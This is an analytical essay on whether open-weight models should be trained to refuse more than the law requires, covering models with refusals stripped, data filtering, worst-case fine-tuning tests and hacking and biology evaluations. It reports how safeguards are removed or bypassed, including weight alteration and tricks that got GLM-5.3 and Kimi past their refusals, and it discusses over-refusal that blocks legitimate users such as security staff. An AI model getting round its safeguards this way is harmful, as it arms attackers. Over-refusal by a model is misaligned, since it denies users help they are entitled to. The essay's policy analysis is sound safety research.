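### How many altered models there are

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated", up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. A search for the label now returns more than 8,000. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report from the same month, says people had used one removal tool to make more than 3,500 altered models since the tool's release in late 2025. Those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures come from the tool's maker.

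*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives a more systematic count of altered models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies that other people had repackaged for ordinary computers. Both figures count repositories, the pages on which people post models, so the number of distinct models is lower. People posted about 89 originals a month before the tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. Roughly half of the later ones, about 800 by early March, were made with the tool. The maker's figure of 3,500 in May may therefore include repackaged copies, or the number may have grown very fast in the spring.

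Download counts are even harder to interpret. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that only look up a file's details. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says the figures are "not deduplicated by user." A server that fetches a model each time it restarts can add to the total every time, and someone who copies a whole collection of compressed versions adds one for each. The count can also understate a model's reach, because one person can download the model once and use it to run a chatbot with thousands of users. Download counts also don't show what anyone asked the model.

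Applications give a slightly better idea of what people use altered models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models, and classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. The rest could be used for good or bad purposes.

### Who removes the refusals

Many users fit neither of the two groups in the futility argument, wrongdoers who remove refusals and honest people who don't. Some would misuse a model if it were easy but would not go to much trouble, and others never change a default, whatever they want from the model.

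The argument that safety tuning doesn't matter when users can remove it is largely right about determined attackers, who will spend days or money to get what they want. A lack of skill doesn't stop them for long either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. The largest models are a partial exception because they need more hardware than most attackers own. An attacker who can't afford the hardware has to find a host willing to run an altered version, though some companies do sell access to altered models.

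Safety tuning may still deter casual or impulsive users. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may lose interest when the model refuses, and an employee furious with a manager may calm down before an altered copy finishes downloading. There is little direct evidence on how many people give up this way, but indirect evidence suggests that convenience matters a good deal. According to 10a Labs, developers created about 30 applications a month with altered models in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in altered models, around the time popular software made them easier to install. If small differences in convenience influence developers, they presumably influence an impulsive teenager at least as much.

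But Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing safeguards, which once took a more informed and persistent person, is now much easier for the average person. If copies without safeguards become as easy to find as the originals, refusals will stop fewer casual users.

Tuning also affects how a model talks to someone who is undecided. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre that the US government supports, told NPR that he worries less about the information altered models give than about how they encourage people. He described one cheerfully calling a bomb plot a great idea. His impression comes from demonstrations, which don't show how often such encouragement changes what a person does. Still, a lonely person drifting towards violence might never look for an altered model, and would then get the responses the original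 was trained to give.

People who keep the default are probably the largest group. They include everyone who uses a product built on an open-weight model and has no access to the weights. The 13 million downloads of models made with the removal tool came over about six months and were spread across thousands of models. That is a little over 2 million a month, while Casper and colleagues reported 3 million a month for the official gpt-oss-120b alone. Both figures have the faults described above, and business servers may inflate the official one more, but they suggest that altered models have not displaced the originals.

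Users who don't try to remove safety tuning put up with its over-refusals, but they also benefit if it keeps a model from encouraging self-harm. Some of them lose the refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that retraining on harmless material can erode a model's safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken them without noticing.

The share of harmful requests that safety tuning stops depends on who makes them. Suppose, hypothetically, that determined attackers make 70% of harmful requests and always get round the refusals, while casual users make the other 30% and give up half the time. The tuning then stops 15% of harmful requests. Whether that justifies the tuning depends on what those requests would have led to and how many honest users the same refusals obstruct.

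The share of users determined to remove safety tuning also depends on the kind of harm. A mass-casualty weapon takes long and careful work, so nearly everyone capable of building one is determined. Sexual images of classmates and encouragement of self-harm more often involve people acting on impulse, or people who did not ask for the harmful answer. Refusals are therefore least effective against the dangers on a severe-harm list and most effective against some personal harms that a short list leaves out.

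That is awkward for anyone who wants a publisher to train a model to refuse only what is on the severe-harm list. A defender of the list can answer that if it covers only open requests for such weapons, it would hardly affect honest users, so stopping even one would-be poisoner would justify it.

### Removability as a reason to leave tuning out

MacCarthy argues that the mere possibility of removing a safeguard is no reason to omit it. Opponents of government safety reviews say that testing open models is pointless because bad actors will use altered ones. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, either by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers.

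MacCarthy's comparison leaves out the monitoring and account bans that only a hosted model allows, but his general point doesn't depend on the comparison. Any adult can open a child-resistant medicine bottle, so the cap doesn't stop a poisoner. Manufacturers fit the caps because small children can't open them, and accept that people with arthritis will struggle. The caps are worthwhile because they protect enough children to justify that difficulty, and each kind of refusal can be judged in a similar way. MacCarthy shows that users' ability to remove safety tuning isn't enough reason to leave it out, but he doesn't show that any particular refusal does more good than harm.

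Easy removal also weakens the complaint that safety tuning restricts owners, as the discussion of Hartford's argument showed. The maker of the removal tool told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate." But anyone who runs a model altered by the tool is no longer bound by those companies' decisions. A critic can argue both that safety tuning fails to stop attackers and that it restricts honest users only by claiming that attackers will take the trouble to remove it and honest users mostly will not. That claim about honest users is plausible for a student with a passing question, but less so for professionals such as the security staff at Hugging Face, who had a pressing reason to find a model that would answer.

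### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Publishers used to describe the risk of an open-weight release by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, while an attacker may use a modified one. Before OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, they tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger one.

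They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with existing open-weight models.

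The standard for concern was OpenAI's High capability level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. Its average on four tests by the non-profit SecureBio was about the same as o3's. It generally did better than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, though often only slightly. The hacking version hardly improved on the original and scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model would add a small amount of biological risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

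Two of the tests show why refusal rates do not measure the danger of a release: retraining can remove refusals, and a model that refuses nothing may still be too weak to do much harm. One test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model refused every question and scored zero, but after retraining it beat OpenAI's human expert baseline of about 20%. In the hacking tests, the original model refused nothing, yet neither it nor the retrained version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

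Refusal rates still measure how a model responds when it hasn't been modified, so they are useful for judging its effect on casual users and others who leave the safety tuning in place. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given. That is useful evidence of what these users would get, but it doesn't show how much the answers would help an attacker.

OpenAI used limited training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might do better than its estimate suggests. But the researchers did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small steps could make open models dangerous even if no single release seemed to matter. The results apply to the models of 2025, and today's open-weight models are far more capable.

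OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise its method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR could recommend only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth only partly addressed.

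The sixth was a request for clear criteria for calling a model High capability. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI tested the model but can't tell what result would have stopped the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, and it says that its conclusions did not change.

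Tse and colleagues now recommend worst-case testing for open-weight models near the frontier. They say a publisher should treat a release as low-risk only if the altered versions people are likely to make are acceptable too. Refusals hardly affect this judgement, because they can't make a release safe if its worst version is too harmful, and they aren't needed to stop determined attackers if it isn't. To make the worst version less harmful, a publisher has to limit what the model can do, for example by controlling what it learns.

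### Filtering hazardous material from the training data

Training a model to refuse requests leaves its hazardous knowledge in place, so researchers have tried to make finished models forget it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed this "unlearning" by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data keeps the model from learning it at all. A filtered model may be willing to answer a question about a weapon, but its answer will be poor.

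O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works. They used another AI model to list terms characteristic of hazardous biology from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched their training data for texts containing at least two of them. Their strictest filter deleted all of these texts, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a later one. For the later stage, they also tried a milder filter, which passed these texts to a small classifier and kept the ones it labelled harmless.

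They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. They tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Because a model could get 46% on the original multiple-choice test by picking the longest answer, they removed questions that models could guess and added a version that hid the choices. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities, and it used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

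In the most important test, O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtering would survive retraining. They trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). The models learned some of the material but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid a rival safeguard that the team had added to a finished model.

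Ten thousand training steps is not many in absolute terms, and O'Brien and colleagues say that an attacker who can manage a hundred could easily do more. They think finding good training material is harder, since the creators of their test spent over $200,000 on the test and its documents. An expense of that size would deter an amateur more than a state.

Filtering has a more basic weakness. When the team gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, the model used it well. A second safeguard could prevent this, but not if someone had also retrained the model. At the time, O'Brien thought this mattered little, because anyone who could find the passage could also read it. In an autumn post, O'Brien (2026) writes that his paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. AI agents now do much of his work, which convinced him that a model can help a great deal even when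 its user already has the documents. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open weights.

Other researchers have tried to make filtering stronger. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the data and also trains the model against the unwanted knowledge while it learns everything else. In a one-billion-parameter model, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, undoing this took over 20 times as much retraining text as undoing filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends filtering to models of protein sequences, which biologists often release openly. Removing viral proteins mainly hurt performance on viral tasks, and it hurt larger models more. That is encouraging, though a protein model is very different from a chatbot. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026)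 filters individual tokens, to avoid discarding a whole document because of one bad passage.

The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data and roughly halved several biological datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model knew about as much biology as its general ability would predict. Half of a dataset may be enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that a filter's details matter a great deal and that publishers rarely disclose enough of them for a proper comparison.

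Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of a model's training than biology knowledge. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping general coding. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still outscored its predecessor. The measures probably had a limited effect because a programmer who understands code well enough to repair a flaw knows much of what an attacker needs. A publisher could filter more aggressively, but it would then sell a worse programming assistant and leave defenders with a weaker tool.

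Filtering is harder to undo than refusals, so it restricts honest specialists more. A virologist can get round a refusal by using an altered copy of the model, but removing refusals doesn't restore knowledge that was filtered out, and retraining is expensive. Filtering is easiest to justify when few people need the knowledge and those who would misuse it are determined, as with biological weapons. Someone could consistently support the legal minimum for refusals and still want publishers to filter such material, but anyone who thinks companies shouldn't narrow lawful use should object to filtering even more than to refusals.

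Filtering training data also cannot replace refusals in every case. Ethayarajh warned that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to tell when someone is using it for harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out abusive text did not consistently make models harder to retrain for abuse, a behaviour that takes no special knowledge. Encouraging a suicidal user to act takes no special knowledge either, so a publisher who wants to prevent that has to train the model to respond differently, even though some users will undo the training.

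## Downstream misuse as a reason to go beyond the law

The most common argument for training a model to refuse more than the law requires is that doing so would protect people whom its users might harm. A publisher can foresee that some users will misuse its model. The law punishes them late or not at all, and the publisher cannot take the model back once the harm starts. On this argument, extra safety tuning would prevent some of that harm, and honest users could tolerate the added restrictions.

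Determined attackers can strip out a model's refusals, so refusals can prevent only the harm that casual users, impulsive users and people who keep the defaults would otherwise do.

### Foresight, punishment and recall

Z.ai plainly foresaw misuse of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). In August 2026 it warned that the model was so good at exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, and it gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. But foresight alone does little to show that Z.ai had a duty to prevent misuse. A maker of kitchen knives can foresee stabbings, and few people conclude that it should stop selling knives or blunt them. A publisher's duty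 depends on how much harm it could prevent and what would be lost by preventing it.

Criminal law mostly punishes attackers after the harm is done. The threat of prison deters people who expect to be caught, but a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members has little to fear, and punishing someone who started an epidemic wouldn't undo it. The existing bans on AI systems barely cover text models, and a new ban would come too late for models people have already downloaded.

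A publisher that is unsure how many refusals to train in should start strict, because a loose release is hard to reverse. Tse and colleagues observe that a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo that decision. Similarly, a publisher that trains in too many refusals can release a looser version a month later, and honest users will switch. If it trains in too few, it can release a stricter version, but anyone who prefers the loose one will keep it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) applies the same reasoning to release, arguing that at each step a company should choose the most open option that the evidence supports, because a model it holds back today may become safer to open as defences improve.

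The risk of downstream misuse is a good reason for caution about a new ability that nobody understands well, but a poor reason for refusing to write insults, which people have long understood.

### Marginal risk

A criminal who can get the same help from a search engine loses nothing when a model refuses. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that research on open models should therefore measure marginal risk, and they set out six steps for doing so. For a model that can undress people in photographs, the steps would go roughly like this:

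1. Identify the threat: who would make the images, of whom, and how they would spread them.
2. Establish how much of this already happens with photo editors and closed services.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as platforms that take the images down.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the abuse more common or more serious, given those tools and defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the increase.
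6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the research on misuse skipped some of these steps. A study might show that a model could do something harmful without checking whether older tools could do it too. They applied the framework to two cases and judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but considerable risk in the creation of fake intimate images. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, when models were far worse at hacking.

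The framework is about whether to release a model, but a publisher deciding on refusals needs to compare the same release with and without them. A very capable model may add a great deal of risk that refusals barely reduce, because the most dangerous users remove them. A mediocre image generator may add almost nothing to what people can already do, yet its refusals might stop a schoolboy who has no other one installed.

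It is also hard to decide what to compare a model with. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that estimates of marginal risk can mislead because evaluators often lack a shared baseline. Thinking Machines Lab used existing open models as the baseline for its open-weight model Inkling and asked whether releasing it would add material risk. The company ran its own tests, some of which paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, and retrained the model to bring out its most harmful abilities. It also gave four outside organisations early access: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how Inkling treated vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to get the model's help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. In the company's own tests, Inkling scored about the same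 as other open models, and Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines Lab calls such a finding important but not sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. That caution is sensible because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares its model's biology results with those of 12 other open models, including Inkling and GLM-5.3. Once one model gives everyone a dangerous ability, each later publisher can truthfully say that its own refusals would prevent very little. If all of them had trained their models to refuse, a casual criminal would have had fewer models to turn to, but no single publisher's estimate would show this. The argument from misuse is therefore stronger for a standard shared by many publishers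 than for one publisher acting alone.

### Sexual images and child abuse material

Most of the evidence on sexual images comes from documented misuse. The scandal over Grok involved a hosted service, but offenders also use models that they run themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation (2023), a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, reported in *How AI Is Being Abused to Create Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged almost 3,000 to be illegal under British law. Offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no company would notice.

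Working offline also makes the images harder to recognise later. A hosted service can embed watermarks in what it generates, but Tse and colleagues point out that a person running open weights can leave them out.

Refusals would probably have stopped few of the forum's users, who were determined and could share altered models with one another. Cleaning the training data would hinder them more. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate is easier to stop, but a model's refusal might just send him to an undressing website. Most of the popular ones were still open to Europeans on the day the EU's ban took effect. The more of these websites regulators close, the more it will matter whether open models refuse, because regulators can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

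If a publisher defines the refusal precisely, a model can refuse to produce child abuse material with very little loss to honest users. No novelist or doctor needs a model to produce a realistic sexual image of a child. Sexual images of adults are harder to handle, because a model cannot check consent.

### Hacking ability in GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Most of the evidence on hacking comes from tests of what a model can do and whether it refuses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

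*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports more mixed results. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and publicly known tricks for getting round refusals mostly failed. But it never refused on ten tasks from ExploitBench, which require a model to build the most powerful attack it can from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

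GLM-5.2 had safety tuning against hacking, but the tuning responded to the user's stated motive, so an attacker who didn't mention theirs would get help. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse all hacking requests, but then the model would also have refused security staff who build exploits to learn how serious a flaw is.

CAISI's comparison with American models is also slightly unfair to Z.ai. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights but used the American models as hosted services with their filters on. The gap in refusals therefore partly reflects those filters, which a publisher can't build into released weights.

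*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's test results for the next model, GLM-5.3, with those for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because of the model's skill at hacking. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives the main figures. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On one of Anthropic's own benchmarks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of the tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 had managed. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. Building it took eight hours, $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

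Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors, though they grant that defenders can benefit too. But their tests also suggest that better refusals would have helped less than this implies. They removed the refusals from a copy of GLM-5.3 by altering its weights, and Kumari reports that the altered copy still performed most of its normal tasks. A better-tuned GLM-5.3 might have resisted the simple techniques, but an attacker could still have altered it. Most of the danger comes from the model's skill, which Z.ai deliberately trained into it.

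The security firm Irregular then tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm about misuse may exceed the threat, based on tests of Kimi K3 by American and British government institutes in July 2026. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which is running whatever code the attacker likes. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. The result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but doesn't cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August.

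Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and CAISI belongs to a government that treats China as a rival in AI, so their choice of comparisons deserves a close look. Their interests are less of a reason to doubt GLM-5.3's capabilities, since Z.ai itself delayed the model's release because of them.

### Recorded attacks

None of these tests shows that criminals use open models, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provides more direct evidence. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. The agency did not consider the attacks novel, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. Good security practice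 would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen.

This misuse is real and involves open models. It is much less clear how much of it a publisher could have prevented, because an attacker whom an open model refuses can alter the model or buy resold access to another one. The rise began shortly after GLM-5.3's release, but the timing alone does not establish that the two are connected.

Anthropic knows about the chikungunya application because the request passed through its servers, but a publisher has no record of what people ask a downloaded model. Having few known cases with open weights is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare. Nobody can tell from the known cases how often a refusal made someone give up, either.

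### Biology

Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with an AI model's help, so the evidence comes from tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. However, CAISI scored willingness and detail, and a detailed answer can be wrong. In Mindgard's experiment with Kimi 2.6, the model was tricked into offering the researcher a guide to building a nuclear weapon, a plan for an assassination or a plan for an attack with AI-designed pathogens, according to CBS News. Its refusals had failed completely, but the experiment doesn't show that the plans would have worked.

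*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some had help from mid-2025 AI models and the rest had only the internet, so the trial measured something close to marginal risk. The models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial is strong evidence that a 2025 chatbot couldn't turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, which would be hard to detect because few people in either group completed the whole set. Today's models are also much more capable, and the trial provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training.

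Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

Zhang recommends that evaluators specify in advance which attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would also help a publisher decide on refusals. A refusal might stop a novice, who, judging by the trial, would have gained little from the answer. A state programme might gain more, but it would remove the refusal. A refusal would make a difference only with people who have enough training to use the help but too little patience or computing knowledge to find an altered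 copy, and there are probably very few of them.

### What defenders gain

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, argues that people defending computer networks need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets many teams find and fix flaws. It also warns that a few closed models would become single points of failure, since they too "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." The signatories want to base protections on demonstrated harms rather than on the assumption that closed systems are safer.

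Capable models help defenders. Hugging Face used one to analyse the break-in to its systems, and Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Mythos Preview is a closed model that Anthropic gave to chosen partners, so its success also supports giving defenders access first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly encourages defenders who have the best closed systems to act before open models catch up. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI doubts that defenders can keep pace once everybody has the same tools. According to The Next Web, he argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

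The letter's first 25 signatories had a good deal to gain from its success. Nvidia makes the chips that run open models, Hugging Face hosts the models, and Meta and Mistral publish their own. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed laboratories, by contrast, would benefit from more scrutiny of open weights. The article also reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. But commercial interest does not explain everyone's position. OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

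In a statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control, but disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants governments to settle the question with evidence by requiring safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

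The letter and the statement are both about restricting or testing models, and neither recommends particular refusals. The letter's reasoning supports leaving out refusals about malware, which defenders have to study. It gives much weaker support for a model that answers every question about pathogens, because a vaccine team doesn't need a complete plan for a weapon. The letter's preference for demonstrated harms also suits some dangers better than others. If a model turns out to be too helpful to swindlers, the publisher can tighten the next version, but waiting for an engineered pandemic to demonstrate the harm would mean acting only after the disaster.

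Amodei criticizes the letter, but his statement offers only limited support for safety tuning. He says guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights, and testing a model before release would not change that.

### Weighing refusals against over-refusal

To judge whether safety tuning prevents enough harm to justify its cost, one can estimate the harm prevented in a year as

N × t × u × h

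Here N is the number of misuse attempts that would succeed if the model helped, t is the share of them that the tuning stops, u is the share of the stopped attempts that would not succeed by other means, and h is the harm from each success. The loss from refusals is R × c, where R is the number of legitimate requests the model refuses and c is the average loss per refusal. The term u represents marginal risk. If everyone can get the same help elsewhere, u and the harm prevented are both zero.

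Every number in the following illustration is invented.

| | Insults | Malware | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (N) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Share that tuning stops (t) | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Share with no other means (u) | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Harm per success (h) | $10 | $20,000 | $1 trillion |
| **Harm prevented** | **$50,000** | **$4 million** | **$25 million** |
| Legitimate requests refused (R) | 200,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
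| Cost of each refusal (c) | $1 | $50 | $100 |
| **Cost of over-refusal** | **$200,000** | **$5 million** | **$2 million** |

Refusing to write insults does little good here, because almost anyone can think of one without help, and it wastes the time of comedians, novelists and content moderators. Giving insults a higher h would not change this conclusion much as long as u stays near zero.

Malware is a close case, and reasonable people can disagree about it because small changes in the guesses reverse the answer. If the police shut down the trade in resold access and u rose from 10% to 15%, the refusals would prevent $6 million of harm and be worth having. But if a refusal delayed one company's staff during a break-in, as happened at Hugging Face, the loss from that case could be far more than $50.

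For pathogens, the table's estimate is based on one attempt in a thousand years that would succeed with the model's help, and on tuning that stops only one attempt in twenty. The refusals would still prevent more harm than they cause unless such attempts were rarer than one in 12,500 years. This is weak support, because nobody can measure a probability that small, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile if one multiplies a tiny chance by a large enough disaster. The result is more persuasive when the refusal is narrow enough to cost very little. If the publisher made the model refuse most laboratory work with viruses and so turned away 2 million legitimate requests, over-refusal would cost $200 million, eight times the harm prevented.

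Researchers can measure some of these quantities. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gives AI agents routine and risky biology tasks and compares how often they refuse each kind. Both kinds may call for instructions on cloning and producing a protein, which is common work with some potential for misuse. The benchmark separates refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's filter. When the filter acts first, nobody can tell what the model would have done, so results from hosted services may reveal little about how the weights behave without it. The most important quantity, u, is also the hardest to measure, because someone would have to follow people whom a model has refused and find out what they did next.

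The calculation also combines harms and benefits that fall on different people. The biologist whom the model refuses is made worse off so that strangers may be safer. Someone who thinks adults are entitled to lawful help may reject that trade-off even if the total benefit exceeds the total harm, though the objection is harder to sustain when a refusal takes ten minutes of the biologist's time and might save strangers' lives.

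### What belongs on a severe-harm list

A request can belong on a severe-harm list if it meets either of two conditions. The harm may be so great that refusing is justified even if it stops only a tiny share of attempts, as with a complete plan for a mass-casualty weapon. Or almost no one may have a legitimate reason to ask, as with sexual images of children, so refusing does little harm. Insults meet neither condition, and neither does malware, because security defenders ask for it every day.

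Fake intimate images of adults are a more awkward case. Suppose that people try to make them with an image model 100,000 times a year, that tuning stops 30% of the attempts, that a fifth of the people it stops have no other way to make them, and that each success does $5,000 of harm. The tuning then prevents $30 million of harm, more than in the pathogen example, although no single image is nearly as bad as a pandemic. A publisher would put such images on its list if it ranked dangers by the total harm it can prevent, but not if it ranked them by the worst single event. Ranking by the worst event keeps the list short and easier for users to predict, but that convenience doesn't make the harm to the people in the images any less severe.

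Encouragement of self-harm fits the formula badly because the user is usually not attempting misuse. A person in a crisis who gets a kind and sensible answer is unlikely to go looking for a cruel one, so u is probably close to 100%. Safety tuning is therefore very useful here, but a bare refusal would be a poor response, and the publisher would do better to train the model to answer well.

A narrow entry for hacking, such as one covering attacks on power grids or hospitals, would mostly stop people careless enough to state their purpose. In tests, GLM-5.2 refused people who announced that they meant harm but helped those who simply asked for an exploit. Someone attacking a hospital doesn't need to mention the hospital when asking for one.

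Tse and colleagues draw "red lines" around a wider set of outcomes, including cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. A publisher can respond to these by filtering data, delaying a release or keeping the weights private. Training the model to refuse every request that could contribute to these outcomes would be a mistake, because most of the steps towards a cyberattack or a manipulative campaign are ordinary programming and writing.

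A list of red lines works better when many publishers adopt it, because someone refused by one model then has fewer others to try. Z.ai co-wrote the framework that contains these red lines, which is modestly encouraging. The Next Web reports that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

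## Reputational harm as a reason to go beyond the law

Reputational harm is the loss that people or organisations suffer when others learn of a model's answers and think less of them as a result. To avoid it, a publisher may also train its model to refuse more requests than the law requires. If the model gives an appalling answer, journalists may write about it, and customers, investors and regulators may think less of the company.

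Reputational harm can also affect deployers and hosts, because they make the publisher's model available. A hospital that deploys the model may lose its patients' trust over an answer that resulted from the publisher's training. A scandal over one open model may also damage the reputation of open release in general and turn legislators against all open models.

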